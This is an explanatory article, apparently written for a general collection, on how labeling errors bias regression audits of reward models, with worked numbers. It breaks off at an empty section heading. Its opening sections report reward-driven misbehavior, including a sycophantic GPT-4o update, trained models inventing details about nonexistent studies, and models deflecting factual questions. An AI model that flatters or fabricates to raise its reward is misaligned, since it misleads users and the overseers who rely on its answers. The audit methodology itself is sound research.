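# Measurement error in automatically labeled features: how it biases audits of reward models, and how to correct for it

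## What is a reward-model audit, and where do automatic labels enter it?

A reward model gives numerical scores to the responses of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use these scores to train the language model to produce high-scoring kinds of response more often. In a reward-model audit, an auditor tries to find out which properties of a response the reward model rewards or penalizes. To do this, the auditor has to know which of many thousands of responses have properties such as being helpful, flattering or honest. Labeling them all by hand is slow and expensive, so auditors usually have another model label them. That model makes mistakes, which can shrink, inflate or even reverse the effects that the audit reports.

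### How a reward model gets its scores

No one writes down for a reward model what a good response is. The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person (or, often now, another model) preferred. Anthropic's public dataset hh-rlhf, a favorite of auditors, holds 160,800 such pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers take an existing language model, add a component that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole until preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained their reward models this way, with a rule named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. The rule turns a difference in scores into a predicted chance of winning:

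P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training raises the probability that this formula gives to the choices people made.

The formula depends only on differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to every response to one prompt would change nothing. The data record which response won, without labeling either one as honest or flattering, so anything that tends to separate winners from losers can raise the score, whether or not the developers wanted it to.

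A reward model's accuracy, the share of fresh pairs on which it picks the winner, does not show what it has learned to reward. Wang and colleagues built one reward model on Qwen and another on Llama, two families of open models, using training pairs from one pool, and matched the two at 79.8% accuracy. They then trained language models against each. Those trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of probes, a modest increase from 83% and 95% before this training. Those trained against the Llama-based one changed more. They left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically by explaining how to look the answer up, compared with 10% and 21% before.

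Similar surprises have occurred in publicly released models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and said the changes weakened its main reward signal, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In another case, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favored metaphors about mythical creatures, and mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI removed the signal, but training of GPT-5.5 had begun before anyone found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

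*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists reward-model biases related to overconfidence, agreement with the user, answer position and redundant whitespace, as well as the familiar bias toward longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, though much less in the four newer models than in the older one.

### From responses to a claim

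Tests like these check for one possible influence on the score at a time, whereas an audit by regression tries to weigh many at once. The auditor collects responses, often the pairs in a preference dataset, and lists features, which are properties of a response, or of the difference between two responses, that might help explain the score. A model called the labeler automatically marks which features each response has. Separately, the auditor records an outcome, which is either the reward model's score or the choice a person made. The auditor then regresses the outcome on the labels and draws a claim from the result, such as "the model rewards harmlessness".

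In a regression of scores on a single yes-or-no feature, the coefficient is the average score of responses with the feature minus the average score of those without it. With several features, each coefficient estimates that difference among responses that are alike on the other listed features.

Suppose a reward model adds exactly 1.0 point for flattery. If the labels are perfect and the responses are otherwise comparable, regressing the score on flattery gives a coefficient of 1.0. With automatic labels, the regression compares the responses labeled flattering with those that were not, and labeling errors make these groups different from the truly flattering and non-flattering responses. The coefficient an auditor gets by treating automatic labels as correct is called the naive coefficient.

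### Three designs

Sharma, Tong and colleagues set the pattern for much of this work in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They studied whether human raters favor responses that tell users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy, authoritativeness and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. For each feature, GPT-4 either picked the response that showed more of it or answered that the two were alike, so the feature took the value +1, −1 or 0.

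A Bayesian logistic regression then predicted the human choice from the features. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, with a weighted sum of the labels in place of the difference in scores. Its prior assumes that every weight is probably close to zero, which pulls the estimates somewhat toward zero even without labeling error. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also raised the chance of winning.

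On pairs not used for fitting, the regression predicted the human favorite 71.3% of the time, nearly as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) that was given the full text. This shows that the labels carry information, but overlapping features can substitute for one another in the regression, so accurate predictions from the full list don't show that any one coefficient is right.

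Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, changed the outcome from human choices to reward scores. They studied two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one from before training on hh-rlhf and one from after. GPT-4-turbo labeled both responses in all 160,800 pairs on 19 features, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions. That makes about six million separate judgments, which explains why nobody asked people to do it. The regression was

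score = prompt effect + sum of (coefficient × label) + remainder

The prompt effect is a separate constant for each pair. It absorbs whatever the two responses have in common, including the arbitrary level of the scores for that prompt. Subtracting one response's equation from the other's removes this constant, so the coefficients depend only on differences within pairs. A pair in which both responses are labeled "harmless" provides no contrast in harmlessness. GPT-4-turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so at most about 43,000 pairs provide direct information about the coefficient of either feature.

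The standard errors come from the longer 2024 version of the paper, where Revel and colleagues also give the coefficients before training on hh-rlhf and the frequency of each label:

| Feature | Coefficient after training (standard error) | Coefficient before training | Share labeled as having it (chosen / rejected responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2.090 (0.014) | −0.846 | 94.2% / 89.5% |
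| Helpful | 1.076 (0.009) | 0.787 | 78.2% / 70.3% |
| Eloquent | 0.812 (0.007) | 1.397 | 32.4% / 26.6% |
| Coherent | −0.383 (0.011) | 0.234 | 87.3% / 79.8% |
| Honest | −0.171 (0.015) | −0.261 | 96.3% / 93.5% |

Scores from the trained model run from −8.5 to 6.2, so a two-point increase for harmlessness is large. Revel and colleagues summarize the result as "The RM [reward model] rewards helpfulness and harmlessness". Read the same way, the last two rows would mean that the model penalizes coherence and honesty. That would be alarming, and the estimate for honesty easily meets the usual standard of statistical significance, at more than eleven standard errors below zero.

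A standard error, though, describes how much an estimate would vary between samples of responses and does not account for errors in the labels. GPT-4-turbo labeled only about one response in twenty dishonest, roughly 16,000, and the honesty coefficient depends on those responses. If a large share of them were mislabeled honest responses, the coefficient measures something other than honesty. Revel and colleagues warn that the labels are not a ground truth. The labeling prompt also does not ask about length, so a preference for long answers could show up in the coefficient of any feature correlated with length.

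Both designs can find only the features on the auditor's list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the features from the data. Its method, WIMHF, starts from embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's content. It subtracts the embedding of one response from that of the other and passes the difference to a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few recurring patterns. The autoencoder represents each pair as 32 numbers, only about four of which are nonzero.

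These 32 features start out unnamed. For each one, a GPT-5 model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "refuses user's request". A smaller model then labels other pairs using only the description, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if those labels correlate significantly with its values. Finally, they fit a logistic regression of the human choice on each feature, controlling for the difference in word count.

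Some of the effects across seven datasets are large. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbot answers, refusing a request lowers the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and Markdown formatting raises it by 19. In hh-rlhf, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowers the predicted win rate by 14 points. On average, the features together achieve 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues say that the effects are correlations and may not be causal.

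Labeling error is unusual here because it can come from the name given to a feature rather than from the feature's value. The value is calculated from the text and comes out the same every time, so in that sense it has no error. But if the feature called "refuses user's request" is also active on answers that merely hedge, the 31 points reflect a mixture of refusing and hedging, while the published claim is about refusing. When Movva and colleagues compare the same feature across datasets, they go back to ordinary labels from a language model, on 10,000 pairs per dataset.

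In the more recent *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used such coefficients to build a reward for training. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 scoring items, had language models score responses on 89 of them, and fitted a weighted sum of the scores to rankings of the same responses. They found that this sum, used as the reward, gave an incentive for sycophancy, and they corrected it by changing the weight, which is a good argument for rewards that people can read. But an error in a coefficient can also carry over into the model trained on the reward. Because the same model scores the items and ranks the responses, a misreading can affect both sides of the regression.

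### Human choices and reward scores

The outcome in an audit may be a human choice, as in the work of Sharma and colleagues and Movva and colleagues, or a reward score, as in SEAL. An audit of choices cannot replace an audit of scores, because a reward model can disagree with the choices it was trained on. In 26% of the pairs it was trained on, the reward model in SEAL gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected.

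The two outcomes also differ in how noisy they are. Human choices are noisy because raters get tired, disagree with each other, and might choose differently on another day. If this noise is unrelated to the features, it mostly makes coefficients less precise, and adding more pairs restores the precision.

A reward score has no measurement noise, because a reward model returns the same number each time it scores the same text. The residual in SEAL's regression therefore represents everything about the text that the 19 labels leave out, rather than measurement error. The auditor does not know the features exactly, however, so all the measurement error in a reward-model audit is in the explanatory variables, where a larger sample does not average it away.

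### Describing a labeler's mistakes

To say how good a labeler is, an auditor needs something to compare it with. This is the reference label: the label taken as the truth, usually from careful human reading, which may itself contain error. Go back to the invented reward model that adds 1.0 point for flattery, and suppose that 300 of 1,000 responses really do flatter the user. The labeler sorts them like this:

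| | Labeled flattering | Labeled not flattering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not flattering | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of responses that have the feature, here 30%. Sensitivity is the share of responses with the feature that the labeler marks as having it, here 240 of 300, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of responses without the feature that the labeler marks as lacking it, here 630 of 700, or 0.90.

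This labeler is decent by most everyday standards, getting 87% of the responses right. Its total is also nearly right, 310 flattering responses against a true 300, because the 70 false alarms and the 60 misses almost cancel. But they cancel only in the count, and the regression compares average scores between groups. Of the 310 responses in the group labeled flattering, 70 are not flattering, which is more than a fifth.

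The reliability of a measured feature is the share of its variance that comes from the true feature. The variance of a yes-or-no label is the share of yeses times the share of noes, which here is 0.31 × 0.69, or 0.214. The chance of a "flattering" label rises from 10% for responses without flattery to 80% for responses with it, a gap of 0.70. The part of the label variance that comes from true flattery is the square of that gap times the variance of true flattery, or 0.70² × (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.103. Reliability is therefore 0.103 divided by 0.214, or 0.48. Although the labeler is 87% accurate, slightly more than half of the variance in its labels does not come from true flattery.

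(GPT-4's three-valued comparisons in the work of Sharma and colleagues would need a table with three rows and three columns, since a labeler can also miss a difference, imagine one, or get its direction wrong.)

Sharma and colleagues checked some of GPT-4's labels by hand and judged that it did the task well. They also got qualitatively similar results with Claude 2 as the labeler. They acknowledge in their appendix that the labels may contain some errors, but do not consider this "a significant issue because we analyze a large dataset". If a large dataset does protect against labeling errors, SEAL's coefficients, which come from more than ten times as many pairs, should be even less affected, including the one indicating that its reward model penalizes honesty.

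## What does random labeling error do to one coefficient?

Collecting more responses reduces sampling error, but it does not protect an audit against labeling errors, because each new response is as likely to be mislabeled as the earlier ones.

Random labeling errors do damage even in the simplest case, where there is one feature and the chance of an error depends only on whether the response has that feature. If the feature is flattery, for example, the labeler misses it in high-scoring responses as often as in low-scoring ones. Statisticians call such errors nondifferential because they carry no information about the reward once the true feature is known. The errors of real labelers may not meet this condition.

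### Features measured on a scale

Suppose the labeler grades flattery on a numerical scale and gives the label W = X + U, where X is the true grade and U is the error. The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true grade or the reward. Each one-unit increase in X adds b points to the reward.

The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the label and the reward, divided by the variance of the label. The errors add nothing to the covariance, which stays at b × var(X), because they are unrelated to the reward. They do add to the variance, which becomes var(X) + var(U). Therefore

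naive slope = b × var(X) / (var(X) + var(U))

The fraction is the reliability of the label, and the shrinking is called attenuation. If the true grades have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, reliability is 0.8, and a true slope of 0.50 points per grade comes out as 0.40.

Some of the responses with the highest labels really are very flattering, and others are milder ones that the labeler overrated. The milder ones get lower rewards, which reduces the average reward at the top of the scale. The reverse happens at the bottom. The same range of rewards is spread over a wider range of labels, so the line is flatter.

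*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2025) gives this derivation for measurements of starlight. The slope shrinks by only 1% when the true values spread ten times as widely as the errors, but by half when the two spreads are equal. Economists see this problem so often that *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) calls it the "Iron law of econometrics", meaning that estimates are usually smaller than expected.

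### Yes-or-no features

Most audit features are yes-or-no questions, and their errors cannot be unrelated to the truth. If a response flatters, the labeler can only err downward, and if it doesn't, the labeler can only err upward. Aigner (1973), in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*, worked out what happens in this case. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, writes the result in a form that is easy to apply:

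naive coefficient = true effect × (share of flagged responses that have the feature − share of unflagged responses that have it)

In the running example, the labeler flags 310 responses as flattering, and 240 of them really are. Of the 690 it doesn't flag, 60 are also flattering. Suppose flattering responses score 1.0 on average and the rest score 0. The flagged group then averages 240/310, or 0.77, and the unflagged group averages 60/690, or 0.09. The regression coefficient is the difference between the unrounded averages, 0.69. This is nearly a third smaller than the true effect of 1.0, even though the labeler is right 87% of the time.

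These labels had a reliability of 0.48, so the formula for graded features would have given a coefficient of 0.48. That is too low because the formula is for labels that rise by one grade, on average, with each extra grade of true flattery. With yes-or-no labels, going from no flattery to flattery raises the chance of a flag from 10% to 80%, so the average label rises by only 0.70. The coefficient is measured in points per full unit of label, so its expected value is 0.48 / 0.70 = 0.69.

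Random errors in a single feature cannot make a rewarded feature look penalized unless the labeler is worse than guessing, meaning that the responses it leaves unflagged have the feature more often than the ones it flags. Revel and colleagues reported a negative coefficient for honesty. If that sign is wrong, something else must have contributed, such as errors in the regression's other features.

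### Rare features shrink more

Suppose the same labeler looks for a feature that only 1% of responses have. Of 10,000 responses, 100 have the feature, and the labeler finds 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900, or 990 responses. Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged responses have the feature, and a true effect of 1.0 shrinks to an estimated 0.07.

An auditor would probably notice a labeler that flags ten times too many responses. Raising its specificity to 0.99 would make it a very good labeler, but it would still produce 99 false alarms and 80 correct flags.

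| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Flagged responses that have the feature | Unflagged responses that have it | Naive coefficient (true effect 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 87% | 77% | 8.7% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 90% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 99% | 45% | 0.2% | 0.44 |

The labeler in the last row is far more accurate than the one in the first, but its coefficient shrinks more. Accuracy is a nearly useless guide to shrinkage here, because a labeler that never flagged anything would also be 99% accurate on this feature.

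Farahat gives a real example, in which a language model read job postings on LinkedIn and flagged those for remote work. In the tenth of the postings where remote jobs were rarest, the model wrongly flagged 10 of 3,502 non-remote postings, a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. But it flagged only 26 postings altogether, so these ten made up 38% of the flagged group. In the tenth where remote jobs were most common, the false-alarm rate was higher, at 2.3%, and only 7% of the flagged postings were wrong. (These counts treat the employer's own "remote" tick-box as the truth. Across the whole dataset, Farahat found that 86% of the apparent false alarms were remote according to their text, so the real error rates were lower.)

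This matters for any audit that ranks features by the size of their coefficients. Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 point for a feature found in 30% of responses and 1.4 points for one found in 1%. With the labelers in the first and last rows of the table, the auditor would estimate 0.69 for the common feature and 0.62 for the rare one, and rank them in the wrong order.

The features in the audit by Revel and colleagues differ about this much in prevalence. GPT-4-turbo found eloquence in roughly 30% of responses and insults in less than 1%. The coefficients were 0.81 for eloquence and −0.24 for insults, but a small labeling error rate could account for most of the difference in size. Suppose GPT-4-turbo caught 80% of insults and wrongly flagged one in every 200 responses that had none. By Aigner's formula, the insult coefficient would then be about a third of its true size, and the true penalty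 would be about 0.7. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the error rates are invented and the formula is for one feature at a time.

Features that almost every response has are just as vulnerable to labeling error, because the regression depends on the few responses that lack them. GPT-4-turbo labeled about 5% of responses dishonest. If it caught 80% of dishonest responses but mislabeled 4% of honest ones, more than three-quarters of its "dishonest" labels would be wrong, and the honesty coefficient would shrink to 22% of its true size.

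### Why more responses do not help

None of the formulas above contains the number of responses. The standard error does depend on it, and falls with its square root. In the running example, suppose that the scores of otherwise similar responses have a standard deviation of 2 points. The true effect is still 1.0:

| Responses | Standard error | Typical 95% confidence interval | Share of such intervals that contain 1.0 |
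|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | −0.17 to 1.55 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.42 to 0.96 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.60 to 0.77 | practically none |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.66 to 0.71 | practically none |

An audit of 100,000 responses gives a very precise estimate of the wrong value. An audit of 100 responses is less informative, but its interval is much less misleading because it is usually wide enough to include the true value.

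*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where labels improve as datasets grow, so that labeling error and sampling error stay comparable in size. It proves that the usual standard errors are then correct, so confidence intervals have the right width, but they are centered on the wrong value. Any remedy therefore has to move the estimate, and the paper derives one such correction. Widening the interval leaves the estimate biased.

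Farahat tested this on the job postings by drawing repeated samples and checking how often the usual 95% interval for the pay gap between remote and other jobs contained the value obtained from the employers' tick-boxes. With 10,000 postings, the interval contained that value less than 10% of the time. With 35,618, the size of the full dataset, it did so in none of 200 samples. The errors in that dataset were partly related to pay, which made the bias larger than random errors alone would have, but with random errors the interval also narrows around a wrong value as the sample grows.

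A large dataset does help an auditor tell whether there is any effect at all. If flattery has no effect on the reward model's scores, flagged and unflagged responses have the same average score however badly the labeler mixes them up, so random errors in a single feature don't create a false effect. They do make a real effect harder to detect. With a reliability of 0.48, an auditor needs about 1/0.48, or 2.1, times as many responses to detect a small effect as with perfect labels.

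Sharma and colleagues set labeling errors aside because their dataset was large. That is a reasonable argument when the goal is to detect whether agreement with the user matters, at least if the errors were random, but a poor one when the goal is to estimate how much it matters or where it ranks among 23 features.

Testing the regression on fresh data would not reveal the problem either. The coefficient 0.69 is the right one for predicting a new response's score from its automatic label, since the new label will be unreliable in the same way. A regression can therefore pass every test of prediction while understating the feature's effect on the reward model's score.

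### Comparing responses within a pair makes it worse

So far the regression has compared responses from the whole dataset, but audits of preference data usually compare the two responses to one prompt. Economists similarly follow the same firms or people over several years and look only at changes, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between them. The resulting coefficients are often disappointingly small. Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, attribute this to the fact that taking differences removes much of the true variation but keeps the errors.

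Let r be the reliability of a label on a single response, and c the correlation between the true features of the two responses in a pair. If the two had nothing to do with each other, subtracting one from the other would double the variance of the true feature. Since they are alike, the variance of the true difference is only 2 × var(X) × (1 − c). The labeler's two errors are separate accidents, so the variance of their difference is the full 2 × var(U). Putting these into the formula for reliability and simplifying gives

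reliability of the difference = r(1 − c) / (1 − rc)

With r = 0.8 and c = 0.7, this is 0.24/0.44, or about 0.55, so a label that preserves 80% of a slope across the whole dataset preserves about 55% within pairs. If the responses are more alike, with c = 0.9, it preserves about 29%.

Giving each pair its own constant, as Revel and colleagues did, does not avoid this. Griliches and Hausman show that with two observations per group, that method gives the same estimates as subtraction.

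For yes-or-no labels the loss is easiest to see by counting. Take 1,000 pairs from the running example, again with c = 0.7. In 237 pairs both responses flatter, in 637 neither does, and in 126 exactly one does. Only those 126 pairs can show what flattery does to the score. The labeler, however, gives different labels to the two responses in about 284 pairs:

- In 91 of them, one response really is more flattering and the labels have it the right way round.
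- In about 190, there is no real difference, and the labeler simply made a mistake on one response.
- In about 3, there is a real difference and the labels have it backward.

The naive coefficient is (91 − 3)/284, or 0.31. The same labels gave 0.69 before.

The similarity of responses in real preference pairs varies by dataset. In hh-rlhf, GPT-4-turbo gave both responses the same helpfulness and harmlessness labels in 73% of pairs, partly because most responses got a "yes" on both. Given how often each label occurs, about 52% of pairs would have matched by chance. The excess suggests that the paired responses really are similar, and when Revel and colleagues read pairs themselves, they found many indistinguishable. Neither result gives a value for c, because both labels and readers can miss real differences. Still, random labeling error should weaken within-pair comparisons a lot in this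 dataset.

Griliches and Hausman also treat errors that are correlated within a group. Subtraction then removes part of the error along with part of the true variation, so it lowers reliability less. This may apply here, because GPT-4-turbo judged each response in the context of the whole conversation, and the two conversations in a pair are mostly identical. An error in interpreting the user's request may have led to the same mislabeling of both responses, which would cancel in a comparison between them. With r = 0.8 and c = 0.7, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would raise the reliability of the difference from 0.55 to 0.71. To estimate that correlation, an auditor would need reference labels for both responses in a sample of pairs.

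Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two responses directly, so it had one chance to err on each pair instead of two. The formula therefore doesn't apply to their labels as it stands. But if most pairs don't really differ in some feature, false differences can still outnumber real ones even when the error rate is small.

### Logistic regression and shrinkage priors

When the outcome is a human choice, auditors use logistic regression, whose coefficients are in log-odds. Suppose a response without flattery has a 50% chance of beating a fixed opponent, and flattery adds 1.0 to the log-odds, which raises the chance to 73%. With the labels from the running example, flagged responses win 68% of the time and unflagged ones 52%. The difference in log-odds is 0.67, close to the 0.69 in the linear case.

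However, effects no longer all shrink by the same factor, and large ones lose a greater share of their size than small ones. A true effect of 3.0 would come out as 1.58, a loss of almost half instead of a third. This happens because log-odds grow without limit as a probability nears 100%, and a few mislabeled responses are enough to keep the flagged group's probability from getting that high.

Michalek and Tripathi (1980) find in *The Effect of Errors in Diagnosis and Measurement* that the bias of logistic regression also typically grows with the rate of misclassification. With one yes-or-no feature and random errors, the bias is still toward zero, because the win rate of a mixed group always lies between the win rates of the groups that make it up. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call it a widespread misconception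 that misclassification only makes results more conservative, since in nonlinear models, or with several features, even random errors can push a coefficient away from zero.

Random noise in the outcome only makes a linear regression's estimates less precise, but Hausman points out that wrongly recorded yes-or-no outcomes bias a logistic regression. If raters click on the wrong response 10% of the time, the 73% in the example falls to 68% and an effect of 1.0 becomes 0.78, even with perfect feature labels. An auditor needs to correct for this only when the goal is to learn what raters actually prefer, rather than to describe the recorded choices, wrong clicks included.

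A prior that favors small weights shrinks the estimates further. Sharma and colleagues used a Laplace prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero, and set its scale to 0.01 because that predicted choices best on held-out pairs. This prior moves the most probable value of a weight toward zero by roughly 1/0.01, or 100, divided by the amount of information the data contain about that weight. For a feature on which the two responses differ in 30% of 15,000 pairs, the information is about 15,000 × 0.30 × 0.25, or 1,125, so the weight shrinks by about 0.09. If the responses differ in only 10% of pairs, it shrinks by about 0.27. These reductions are substantial, since even the largest effect in that study, about 6 percentage points, corresponds to a weight of only 0.24.

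The prior therefore shrinks the weights most for features that differ least often, which are also the features most exposed to labeling errors. Suppose the true weight of a feature is 0.30 and the responses differ on it in 30% of pairs. If labeling errors multiply the weight by 0.69, as in the running example, they reduce it to 0.21, and the prior reduces it further to about 0.12. A larger dataset reduces only the shrinkage from the prior. With ten times as many pairs, the prior lowers the weight by less than 0.01, and the estimate is about 0.20, a third below the true weight.

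## What happens when features are correlated, or when the labeler and the reward model make the same mistakes?

When an audit has a single feature and random labeling errors, a real effect shrinks but keeps its sign, and a feature without an effect gets a coefficient near zero. Both results can fail when the regression contains several correlated features, because one feature's effect can show up in another's coefficient. They can also fail with a single feature if the labeler tends to mislabel responses that the reward model scores unusually high or low.

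### How a noisy control creates a false effect

Suppose a reward model's score depends only on quality, not flattery, and rises by one point for each unit of quality. Both features have a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.5, perhaps because careful writers also tend to be polite. The labeler measures flattery exactly but quality with a reliability of only 0.6. An auditor tests whether the model rewards flattery by regressing the score on both labels, with the quality label included as a control.

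The regression gives quality a coefficient of 0.53 and flattery a coefficient of 0.24. Suppose two responses have the same quality label, but one is more flattering. Because the label is noisy, their true quality can differ, and since flattery tends to accompany quality, the more flattering response is probably better. It scores higher on average because it is better, but since the quality labels are equal, the regression attributes the difference in score to flattery.

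With r for the reliability of the quality label and c for the correlation between the two true features, the false coefficient is

effect of quality × c(1 − r) / (1 − rc²)

Here that is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.85, or 0.24. It disappears if the quality label is perfect or if the features are uncorrelated.

Suppose everything else about the text adds a variance of 1 to the scores. With 15,000 responses, the standard error of the flattery coefficient is about 0.01, so the estimated coefficient is almost 23 standard errors from zero even though flattery has no effect.

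The same mechanism can reverse a coefficient's sign. If the model actually penalizes flattery by 0.1 points per unit, the regression estimates a reward of about 0.14 (0.24 − 0.10). Any penalty smaller than 0.24 would look like a reward. If the flattery label also has a reliability of 0.6, the coefficient shrinks to 0.08 but stays positive. In general, random noise in a feature's own label shrinks its coefficient without changing the sign, but noise in other features' labels can change the sign.

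A reliability of 0.6 is not especially low. The labeler in the running example had a reliability of 0.48, even though it was right on 87% of responses. If it labeled quality as a yes-or-no feature, with flattery equally common and again correlated with quality at 0.5, a true quality effect of 1.0 would give flattery a false coefficient of 0.30. Comparing responses within pairs lowers reliability, which makes the false coefficient larger. If the reliability of a quality label falls from 0.8 across the dataset to 0.55 within pairs, the false coefficient roughly doubles, from 0.13 to 0.26.

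Revel and colleagues took a standard precaution against correlated features. They computed each label's variance inflation factor, which measures how well the other labels predict it, and dropped features with a factor above 5. This protects against imprecise coefficients but not false ones. In the example with quality and flattery, the factor is only about 1.2, so the check would keep both features.

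Psychologists and epidemiologists have long known about this problem. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with an example. On hot days people buy more ice cream and more people die in swimming pools, so the two are correlated until an analyst controls for temperature. They simulated 120 days and replaced the measured temperature with ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4. The correlation was 0.49 with no control, −0.02 after controlling for the real temperature, and 0.33 after controlling for the ratings. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream seemed to have an effect of its own in 92% of cases.

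They also calculated how often the usual significance test would find a false effect in studies of different sizes. A test that works properly would do so 5% of the time:

| Sample size | Correlation of the control with the predictor and the outcome | False effects at reliability 0.8 | False effects at reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

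The error rate rises down the table even though the correlations get weaker, because a larger sample makes the test more sensitive to the false effect as well as to real ones. The error rate typically peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range the labels are too noisy to reveal anything, and above it controlling for the other feature removes most of the false effect. The earlier argument for a large dataset, that it at least shows reliably whether a feature has any effect, therefore holds only when the other features in the regression are measured well.

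### The mixture matrix

With many features, matrix notation is the easiest way to keep track of which effect ends up where. Let X be the true features and W their labels. If the errors are nondifferential and no unlisted property of the text interferes, a large sample gives

naive coefficients = M × true coefficients, where M = Var(W)⁻¹ Cov(W, X)

Var(W) contains the variances and covariances of the labels, and Cov(W, X) the covariances between labels and true features. Each naive coefficient is therefore a weighted sum of all the true ones, with weights from one row of M. In the example with quality and flattery, M is

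| | Weight on true effect of quality | Weight on true effect of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Naive coefficient of quality | 0.53 | 0 |
| Naive coefficient of flattery | 0.24 | 1 |

With perfect labels, M has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each effect is attributed to the right feature. If there is only one graded feature and the errors are independent, M is a single number, the reliability.

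M does not depend on the reward, so it is the same for two reward models studied with the same labels on the same responses, as in the study by Revel and colleagues. If the two models' naive coefficients differ by more than sampling error, the models reward something differently, but the feature whose coefficient differs may not be the one they reward differently.

An auditor can calculate Var(W) from the automatic labels alone, but needs the true features of at least some responses to calculate Cov(W, X). Without those true features, the auditor can't determine how the effects have been mixed.

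### When the errors follow the reward

So far the labeler's mistakes have had nothing to do with the reward once the true features are known. Suppose instead that the labeler partly mistakes fluency for helpfulness, and that the reward model rewards fluency and nothing else. Let H be true helpfulness and F fluency, unrelated to each other and each with a variance of 1:

label W = H + 0.5F + noise (variance 0.25)

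reward = F

The label has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.5, and its covariance with the reward is 0.5. The regression coefficient on "helpful" is therefore 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, although helpfulness has no effect on the reward. Even if each unit of helpfulness lowered the reward by 0.3 points, the coefficient would still be positive, at 0.13.

Statisticians call such errors differential. Even a small number can bias an audit, and a table of error rates does not reveal them. In the running example, the labeler wrongly flagged 70 of 700 non-flattering responses. Suppose those 70 are the only warm responses, and the reward model gives one point for warmth and none for flattery. The flagged group then averages 70/310, or 0.23 points, and the unflagged group averages zero. The audit therefore shows a reward for flattery that does not exist, even though the labeler's sensitivity and specificity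 are unchanged.

If the auditor suspects that fluency causes the labeling errors and has a perfect label for it, adding that label to the regression removes the bias. Fluency gets its correct coefficient of 1, and the coefficient on helpfulness drops to zero. The error was differential only because the regression left out fluency. A noisy fluency label removes only part of the bias. With a reliability of 0.6, it leaves helpfulness with a false coefficient of 0.15.

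Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a small study, *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They compared 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions to reasoning problems, and trained a sparse autoencoder whose features separated the two groups. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% put their final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. They concluded that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete, although it would have been natural to label them "good reasoning".

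Duan and Pelger, in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, expect errors of this kind whenever a language model turns text into regression variables. They describe the bias as correlated with both the outcome and the other variables and unknown in sign, so an analyst can't assume the naive coefficient is a cautious estimate. In their simulations, with 5,000 observations and three patterns of systematic error, the usual 95% interval contained the true value in 0%, 0% and 1.6% of repetitions. They also criticize the common practice of reporting how often the labels agree with a hand-checked subset and then running the naive regression, because high agreement gives "a false sense of security".

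### Do labelers and reward models share mistakes?

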